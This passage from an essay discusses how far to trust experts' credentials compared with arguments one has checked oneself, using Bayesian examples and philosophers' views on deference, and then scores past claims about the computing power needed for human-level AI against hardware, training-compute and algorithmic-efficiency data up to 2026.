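An example with invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose somebody claims that a certain computer is powerful enough for human-level AI, and before hearing their argument you give the claim odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. You then check the argument and find no mistakes, and you think an argument this good is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance.

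The speaker also has impressive credentials. You think people with such credentials are twice as likely to endorse a claim of this kind if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 percent.

The last step is a mistake if the speaker believes the claim largely because of the argument you have just checked. The factor of 2 is how much more often experts endorse true claims than false ones in general. You need the same ratio for claims that already have an argument this good. If that ratio is 1.2, the odds become 3.6 to 9, or a probability of about 29 percent.

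Suppose there are 10,000 claims of this kind, of which 1,000 are true. Good arguments exist for 60 percent of the true claims (600) and 20 percent of the false ones (1,800). Experts endorse 60 percent of all the true claims (600) and 30 percent of all the false ones (2,700), which gives the factor of 2. But a plausible argument for a false claim can fool experts as well as you. So among the claims with good arguments, experts endorse 72 percent of the true ones (432) and 60 percent of the false ones (1,080). Of the 1,512 claims with both a good argument and an endorsement, only 432, or about 29 percent, are true.

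| What the listener takes into account | Factor for the argument | Factor for credentials | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 10 percent |
| Credentials only | 1 | 2 | 18 percent |
| The checked argument only | 3 | 1 | 25 percent |
| Both, allowing for the overlap | 3 | 1.2 | 29 percent |
| Both, as if they were independent | 3 | 2 | 40 percent |

If the credentials added no evidence once you had checked the argument, their factor would be exactly 1 and the answer would stay at 25 percent. Broderick couldn't judge the argument, so the second row applies, and credentials count in full.

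### Steps the reader can't check

Most readers are somewhere between Broderick and an expert. They can redo Moravec's multiplication but can't judge his inputs, so credentials in the relevant field still matter for each input.

Readers also misjudge what they have checked. In *Preemptive Authority*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann imagines a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator and asks how far it would stand off the ground if it were 12 metres longer. Most people feel sure that the gap would be close to zero, but it is 1.9 metres. It is better to believe a mathematician than to rely on that feeling, but a reader who remembers that a circle's circumference is 2π times its radius can find the answer without help, by dividing 12 by 2π.

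Some philosophers give nearly the opposite advice from Yudkowsky's, that authority should screen off argument. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes Linda Zagzebski's version, which she adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. She thinks you should replace your own reasons with an expert's judgement rather than weigh the two against each other. Similarly, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without considering how much of a hurry he is in.

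Raz defended this with an argument about track records. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do on some kind of question, and you make up your own mind first, then lean towards the authority's answer when the two differ. You will be wrong only as often as the authority when you end up agreeing with it, but as often as before when you still overrule it. You would therefore do better never to overrule it.

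Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to guess green only 75 percent of the time, so they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of the time.

Raz's argument is sound if, as he assumes, "there is no other relevant information available". A person watching the light has no clue to the next flash except the overall frequency. Someone who has found an arithmetical mistake in an expert's estimate does have other relevant information, specific to that estimate. Raz's argument is therefore good advice for Broderick, but a reader who can follow the calculation doesn't have to ignore the calculation.

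Lackey also objects that members of a cult can sincerely judge that they will do better by believing their leaders, which would make their beliefs rational under Zagzebski's rule. She adds that the rule prevents a churchgoer from using what she knows about men and women to reject a trusted pastor's statement that women are morally inferior. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh along with everything else they know. Mizrahi goes further in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, arguing that an expert's saying something is only weak support for it.

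Grundmann has a better argument for deference than the one about track records. An expert has normally considered everything a layperson knows about the subject. If the layperson adds her own reasons to the expert's verdict, she either counts them twice or brings back considerations that the expert had good grounds to dismiss. This is the same mistake as in the 40 percent answer, except that the layperson starts with the expert's verdict and then adds the argument.

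But Grundmann says the argument works only if the layperson has no reason to think that she knows something relevant that the expert doesn't, that the expert's judgement rests on reasons from outside his field, or that the same evidence could support several equally rational conclusions. Hardware claims meet these conditions poorly. There was no tested method for finding the least computing power needed, so an expert had to go beyond what his field could tell him. And careful people who agree on the number of nerve signals can still disagree by a factor of a hundred about how many operations each signal is worth.

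Deferring also requires knowing whom to defer to. Lackey points out that when experts disagree about a whole approach, a layperson may have no undisputed way to tell which of them is reliable. Goldman's criteria help, though they won't always settle the question. Drawing on Goldman, Lackey also narrows the problem by noting that experts who disagree about the main question often agree about which evidence bears on it. Bostrom and Moravec disagreed about how much computing power it takes to match a brain, but a reader could learn from either of them that the answer depends on how much of the brain's detail a program has to copy.

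*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that full deference to an expert gives problematic results when the reader already holds the same belief, perhaps for the same reasons. A reader who had worked through Moravec's estimate would have to set the calculation aside and accept the result only because Moravec believes it. If someone then corrected the figure for the size of the retina, the reader couldn't say how the estimate should change.

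### What the expert hasn't said

Hanson told Yudkowsky in 1998 that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big ideas, you could put them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is very far from true, he thought progress must depend on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to collect. This was his explanation for why AI researchers know more than they write down.

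An experienced researcher might be right that a design won't work and still explain it poorly, just as the nurses spotted infections in babies before they could say how they did it. But the nurses had learned by seeing which babies turned out to be ill. McCarthy had no such feedback about hardware for human-level AI, so he can't have developed an intuition for how fast the computer must be.

To find out whether unstated knowledge is behind a disagreement, the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2008) suggested asking the other person what you would believe if you had all their reading and experience. He found that people rarely answer that you would agree with them. If a well-informed friend usually admits that you would still disagree, but this time insists that you would change your mind, Caplan thinks you should move towards the friend's view at once. This only works if the friend is honest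 and has some insight into his own reasons. It would be less useful with Voss, who had kept some of his algorithms secret and was selling the design. He could have sincerely said that anyone who saw the rest would agree with him, but so could an entrepreneur whose secret algorithms didn't work.

Experts may also have good arguments that they don't bother to give. Marginal Revolution's *Very good sentences* (2021) quotes Hanson as saying that when he argues with people of higher status, they take care to offer good arguments if the elite considers his position reasonable, but feel comfortable offering "very weak and incoherent arguments" if he goes against the elite consensus. A poor reply to an unusual claim is therefore only slight evidence that the experts have no better one. Yudkowsky avoided this problem in his 2007 examples by having each speaker say that his explanation was the best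 he could possibly give. Atkins's instruction to read the literature was obviously not the best argument she could give, and it gave Poley almost no evidence about whether the literature supported her.

### Arguments chosen because they persuade

An argument also deserves less weight if the speaker picked it out of many. In the invented example, a good argument was available for 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, which gave the factor of 3. Suppose instead that the speaker makes several independent attempts to construct an argument, each with those chances of success, and shows you only the best result.

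| Attempts | Chance of a good argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Factor | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 20 percent | 3 | 25 percent |
| 3 | 94 percent | 49 percent | 1.9 | 18 percent |
| 10 | Over 99 percent | 89 percent | 1.1 | 11 percent |

If it took ten attempts to produce an argument that passes all your checks, that argument barely raises your estimate above the 10 percent you started with. This can happen even when the speaker is honest. On a busy mailing list, many people propose arguments, and the others remember and repeat the convincing ones.

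Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, so a speaker can choose one that suits his claim. Someone who wanted to show in 1999 that existing machines were fast enough could cite Bradbury's count of the neocortex, which gives as little as 2 × 10^11 operations per second, and leave out Bostrom's 10^17. A reader could check every multiplication in Bradbury's message, find no errors, and still not know that a much higher estimate had been left out. It would be more useful to ask the speaker which other estimates he knew about and why he preferred this one.

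An argument can also look complete because nobody has written the reply yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes this point about the argument for a fast take-off, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time. In the early 2000s its supporters hadn't addressed many possible counterarguments, and a number of readers changed their minds when other people later published some of them. Checking the original argument line by line in 2001 wouldn't have revealed those objections. Credentials are useful here if they belong to somebody who has looked for objections and knows the field well enough to find them.

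Some people would rather not examine persuasive arguments. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the view that conspiracy theories are traps that can catch even clever people, who should protect themselves by repeating "trust experts". That advice wouldn't have settled the disagreement between Poley and Atkins, because Poley could have trusted Minsky's opinion on hardware and Atkins could have trusted the experts who disagreed with Minsky.

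## How have the hardware claims fared by 2026?

Poley gave Hal-2001 a date, so you can score it without deciding how far to trust experts. The year 2001 ended with no sign of such a machine. It is hard to believe that a military had one and has kept it secret for 25 years while companies spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build the same thing.

Voss was wrong too. His company's forecast of three to six years expired in 2012, and the looser forecast he made in 2007, of less than ten years, expired in 2017. By then programs could beat the best human Go players and name the objects in a photograph, but none could do an ordinary office job.

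Moravec did much better with his prediction that cheap machines would have hardware equal to a brain in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives its speed as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is close to Moravec's figure of 10^14 for a brain, so his prediction came true more or less on time, but only for arithmetic. By his rule of a megabyte per MIPS, a human-equivalent machine also needs 100 terabytes of memory, about 4,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes. The prediction's success also doesn't show whether a brain really needs 10^14.

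Hall's curve was too steep. It projected that a $1,000 machine would perform 1,000 teraops by 2020. The RTX 4090 graphics card cost more, came out two years later and reached 83 teraops, or perhaps 1,000 with the lowest-precision arithmetic.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The leading AI systems of late 2026 hold conversations, answer questions about long documents, and write and test software. They have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. They can also work as agents, carrying out many-step jobs without a person guiding each step, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

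That is roughly where the trend was heading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They related the scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By their formula, GPT-5, from August 2025, could manage tasks of about three hours, and this length was growing 7.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 23 hours by August 2026.

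Whether this counts as human-level depends on the definition.

| Standard | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The four areas Poley thought might still need inventions (speech in noise, objects in clutter, conversation, reading) | Yes |
| Telling a dog from a cat and answering a four-year-old's questions, which Minsky missed in 2008 | Yes |
| Most human professions, as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom's survey) | No for manual work, arguable for office work |
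| Inventing new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann (Byrnes) | Arguable in mathematics, no across science as a whole |
| Every task, better than people (Grace and colleagues' survey) | No |

Reasonable people can disagree about whether the systems of 2026 meet the definition at the start, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. The systems are far better than most people at some of that work, but their makers still need people to choose, steer and check a lot of it. Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-equivalent machines by 2028 may therefore turn out early, right or late, depending on who judges it. A generous definition doesn't help Poley's or Voss's claims, because no machine of 2001 or 2012 would fully pass even the first two rows.

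### What these systems used

Companies build such systems by training a network on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then improving it by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

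That total also covers reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the discussion site LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even 10^26 FLOP is about 300 times what training GPT-3 took, and about 100 times what a brain performs in thirty years at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

It also leaves out the experiments that taught the company how to train the model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show why experiments matter so much:

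speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

By this formula, the same researchers with a thousandth of the computing power would progress about 22 times more slowly (1,000^0.45). Nobody has tested the formula over so wide a range, but if it is even roughly right, the researchers of 2000 were poorly equipped to find a program that their computers might have been able to run.

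Ability also depends on more than predicting text well. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. o3 scored higher because it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Each answer therefore takes more compute, so the compute needed to run a model now depends on how long it reasons as well as on its size.

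### A supercomputer of 2000

How would the best hardware of the mailing-list era have coped with all this? ASCI White, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the fastest computer in the world at the end of 2000. It had 8,192 processors in 512 linked machines, about 6 terabytes of memory, and a top speed of 12.3 trillion operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would have taken it

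10^26 ÷ (1.23 × 10^13) = 8.1 × 10^12 seconds, or about 258,000 years.

No computer sustains its top speed on real work. At the roughly 7 trillion operations per second that ASCI White reached on the standard benchmark, the run would have taken about 450,000 years.

Running a finished model is a different matter. The makers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can work out what it needs. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them at a time. Language models write in tokens, which are word fragments averaging about three quarters of a word, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter:

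2 × (3.2 × 10^10) = 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token.

Dividing ASCI White's top speed by this gives about 190 tokens a second.

The model would have fit in memory at one byte per parameter, taking up a terabyte, a sixth of what the system had, but not at the eight bytes its processors normally used for a number. Memory speed would also have limited how fast the model ran. If each of the system's 512 machines could read 10 gigabytes a second from its own memory, together they could read the 32 billion active parameters 160 times a second, which is close to the limit set by the processors' arithmetic speed.

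Communication would have been the tightest limit. Kimi K2 passes each token through about 60 layers, one after another, and if all 512 machines share the work, they have to combine their results about twice per layer. Combining results in pairs takes nine rounds, because 2^9 = 512. If a message took 20 microseconds, which is roughly right for the time, each token would need

60 × 2 × 9 × 20 microseconds = about 22 milliseconds

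for messages alone. That caps the speed at about 45 tokens a second. With all the usual waste, 10 to 30 is a more realistic guess, and even 10 is faster than people talk.

These assumptions are rough, and a programmer might do better by splitting the work over fewer machines, but the conclusion holds even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. ASCI White, the best supercomputer of 2000, could have run a conversational program in near real time, although nobody would write that program for another 25 years and ASCI White could never have trained it. Yudkowsky's 1999 dates implied that a single supercomputer was more than a thousand times too slow for a self-improving AI. If a model like Kimi K2 could serve as his "seed", he was too pessimistic about the hardware needed to run it.

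Smaller machines do much worse. Voss's PC of 2002, at perhaps 4 billion operations per second, would have needed 16 seconds for each token if it could have held the model, but its memory was 2,000 times too small. A Cray-1, the best candidate for McCarthy's computer of 1977, had about 8 megabytes of memory and a top speed of about 160 million operations per second. At that speed, each token would have taken almost seven minutes.

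### How fast do better methods close the gap?

Running at top speed for a year, ASCI White would perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP requires 258,000 times as much. Better algorithms reduce the computation a run needs, so in principle they could close that gap without any change to the hardware.

Ho and colleagues measured how fast the requirement falls. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

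C = k × log F + b.

The value k measures how much extra computation helps when the methods stay the same. Its average was 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. Among the best models, b was rising by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in computation is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold.

The yearly saving is very uncertain. One LLaMA family gives a fourfold saving, another fivefold and the third twentyfold, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to drop it. If one of these rates continues and applies to a machine as small as ASCI White, the number of years until that machine could train a model of late-2026 quality in one year is log(258,000) ÷ log(yearly saving).

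| Yearly saving | Where the rate comes from | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | LLaMA 2 family | 9 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 7 |
| 20-fold | LLaMA 3.1 family | 4 |

At the central rate, somebody could do it by about 2033 on a computer from 2000. That would vindicate the people who said the hardware already existed. But this assumes the rate is the same at different scales, which Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test.

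### Do the savings reach small computers?

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well.

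Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements saved a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlap. Adding rough figures from other studies for better data and a few other inventions raised the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

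Much of the missing efficiency appeared when they made the models bigger. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a low standard of prediction, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one that takes more computation. They extrapolated this advantage to 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and, for an early version of the Transformer, to about 350-fold at 2023 budgets. With everything included, the total efficiency gain was 3,360-fold. These estimates extend far beyond the experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

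For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20, compared with 32 from ordinary progress in chips. At that rate, 1.35-fold a year, ASCI White would need 42 years to close the gap instead of seven. ASCI White could do 10^16 operations in 14 minutes, so a year-long run on it would be much larger and would benefit more from better algorithms, though probably less than the runs at today's leading companies.

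*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the figure of 22,000, considered the same possibility and judged the effect negligible. But it relied on published results from hundreds of models. In such data the newest methods appear mostly in the biggest models, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale. Gundlach and colleagues could vary one and hold the other fixed, so their evidence on this point is better, even though their models were small.

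*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates what follows with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

With T = 10 and A = 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms a thousand times better changes nothing, because the computer is too small to use them. With T = 1,000, the same improvement raises capability from 100,000 to a million. If capability works this way, better algorithms could not make up for the limits of the computers of 2000, however good the algorithms were.

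But the same paper offers another explanation, which is much more favorable to the hardware claim. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because they were designing for large computers. Hardly anyone with a billion-dollar budget has tried to find the best way to use 10^16 operations. If so, the small savings at small scale reflect where researchers looked and are weak evidence of what a small computer can do.

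*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, found a 44-fold reduction in the computation needed over seven years. That figure gives a further reason for caution, because such measurements can begin only once some program can do the task. Before then, the best known methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computation, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the inventions that reduced it to a practical level. The largest gains may therefore come before anyone can measure them, which would also apply to human-level AI if it hasn't arrived yet.

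### What a missed date refutes

For Voss to succeed, some program had to be able to make an affordable computer of the time human-level, and his company had to find that program by 2012. The missed date shows that either no such program was possible or his company didn't find it in time, but it doesn't show which.

How much the failure should lower your confidence in the hardware depends on how easy you thought the programming would be. Suppose that in 2006 you gave a 50 percent chance that such a program existed, and a 10 percent chance that Voss would find it in time if it did. By the end of 2012 your confidence in the hardware should have fallen only to

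(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47 percent.

If you had shared his optimism and given him an 80 percent chance of finding it, the answer would be

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17 percent.

So Voss's missed deadline should have worried his supporters much more than anyone else. Even they could have kept believing that the hardware was powerful enough by admitting they had been wrong about his design.

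The success of later systems doesn't refute the weak claim either, because it doesn't show how little computation would have been enough. Still, a 2002 PC is unlikely to have been powerful enough, because it had only 512 megabytes of memory.

The stronger claim, that people could have found the program with the computers they had, looks much less plausible than it did in 2000. The researchers who built the systems that finally worked had vastly more computing power for training and experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers can miss an invention whose benefits grow with scale, because it may look unimpressive on a small machine. The Transformer might not have been such a case, since it had a clear advantage even in their small tests.

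### Is a gaming PC enough?

The claim still has serious defenders. In a January 2023 post, Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 was powerful enough for human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC in 2033 would be powerful enough to run such an AI at one-fifth of human speed or faster. He updated the post as recently as December 2025 and has kept both figures.

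He defines his claim more carefully than most people who made similar claims around 2000. It is about running the AI, and he leaves training for a separate discussion. He allows researchers about three years to make the program efficient after they learn how to write it. He also sets a high standard for human-level AI, the ability to do science like von Neumann, and is confident that reaching it will take important new ideas.

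Byrnes starts his estimate of the arithmetic from Carlsmith's ranges of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. He thinks the evidence favours the lower synapse count and the lower firing rate, which reduces the top of the first range to 10^14. He also takes 1 FLOP per signal, partly because one model of how neurons combine their inputs needs only simple logic. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the card can do.

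On this count alone, the card would fall slightly short at the top of the range. Byrnes thinks it is more than powerful enough because he would divide the requirement by perhaps another 100, to account for the difference between simulating neurons and writing a program that does the same job directly. He says he is stating this number without justification. In 2025 he illustrated the idea with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly on a PC took about 3 gigahertz, while programs that accepted small errors needed only 25 megahertz, 120 times less. But the programmers who wrote the less exact versions knew what the console's parts were for, which nobody yet knows for most of the brain's circuits, and their programs still needed about eight times the console's speed.

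**Memory** is the more surprising part of Byrnes's argument. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes, and that it stores 100 times as much as any person does about the subjects language models cover, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take about a gigabyte. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, a rate he finds rather high, also comes to about 10 gigabytes. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through everything a person knows 100 times a second.

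One commenter brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, they would take up 9 gigabytes, before counting anything else he knew. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 and said the change made little difference to his conclusion. But 100 gigabytes of knowledge would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and a PC fetches data from elsewhere much more slowly.

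Another reader objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language needs. Byrnes answers that people do better than such models mainly at working out how to do something new, which he thinks depends more on how they learn than on how much they have stored. Whether he is right is probably the most important open question about his memory estimate, and the brain's anatomy doesn't settle it.

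### Sparse computation

The most technical objection is that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. The brain is sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others and few are active at once. One commenter argued that a card imitating this would spend most of its calculations multiplying zeros. To represent 10^14 real synapses, it would have to process about 10^15 entries, most of them zero, 100 times a second. That would take 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 cards. The card could instead skip the zeros, but then it would have to read 10^14 bytes a second, 100 times what one card can.

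The commenter also thought it wouldn't help to point out that a brain holds only a few gigabytes of knowledge, because compactly stored knowledge takes more computation to use. A program that packs its knowledge tightly may have to search all of it to answer any question, while one that spreads it out can go directly to the relevant part. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses to save computation.

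Byrnes replied that if this were true, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex, running at 10^13 FLOP/s, does roughly what GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, or 3 × 10^12 operations. He estimated that GPT-3 does comparable work in 3 × 10^11 operations, a tenth as many. The commenter redid the calculation with 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain and a higher figure for GPT-3, and got 3 × 10^11 operations for the brain and 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3, almost three times as many. The inputs are too uncertain for the comparison to support either of them, and nobody knows how many passes through GPT-3 are equivalent to one human thought.

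A computer engineer who designs AI hardware made a simpler estimate. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all updating 1,000 times a second, and calculated that 17 Nvidia H100 chips could in theory do the arithmetic. Storing one byte per connection, however, would take 68 terabytes of memory, which by his count would require about 960 chips. His update rate is at least a thousand times Carlsmith's, but the memory figure doesn't depend on it.

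Byrnes objected that this assumes one simulated neuron for every real one. The engineer had said that people would probably find something much better than the brain's layout, as aircraft designers did when they gave up on flapping wings. Byrnes asked why that better design would still need 68 terabytes, when existing programs for language, speech and vision need 100 to 100,000 times less. The engineer conceded that it probably wouldn't need exactly that much, but still doubted that one RTX 4090 would be enough. Byrnes had the stronger argument about the estimate, because a count based on the brain can't show how much memory a different design would need, but it doesn't follow that the card's 24 gigabytes would be enough.

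The large models of 2026 support the worry about memory, at least for the way companies build AI now. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have roughly 3.6 trillion parameters and use about 450 billion of them for each token. An RTX 4090 could do the arithmetic for about 90 tokens a second. But at a byte per parameter, the whole model would take up 3.6 terabytes, 150 times the card's memory. Even if the model fitted, reading the active parameters for each token would limit the card to about two tokens a second.

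Byrnes expects human-level AI to work differently from these models, so their size doesn't directly test his claim. But the situation does resemble the one he thought most likely if he turned out to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, where researchers never discover some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation and use bigger machines to compensate.

Byrnes sees a similar puzzle in training. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as that engineer's next year of work. Karnofsky had suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,600 times less than 10^26. If a program could learn that efficiently, a gaming PC could both train and run it. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.
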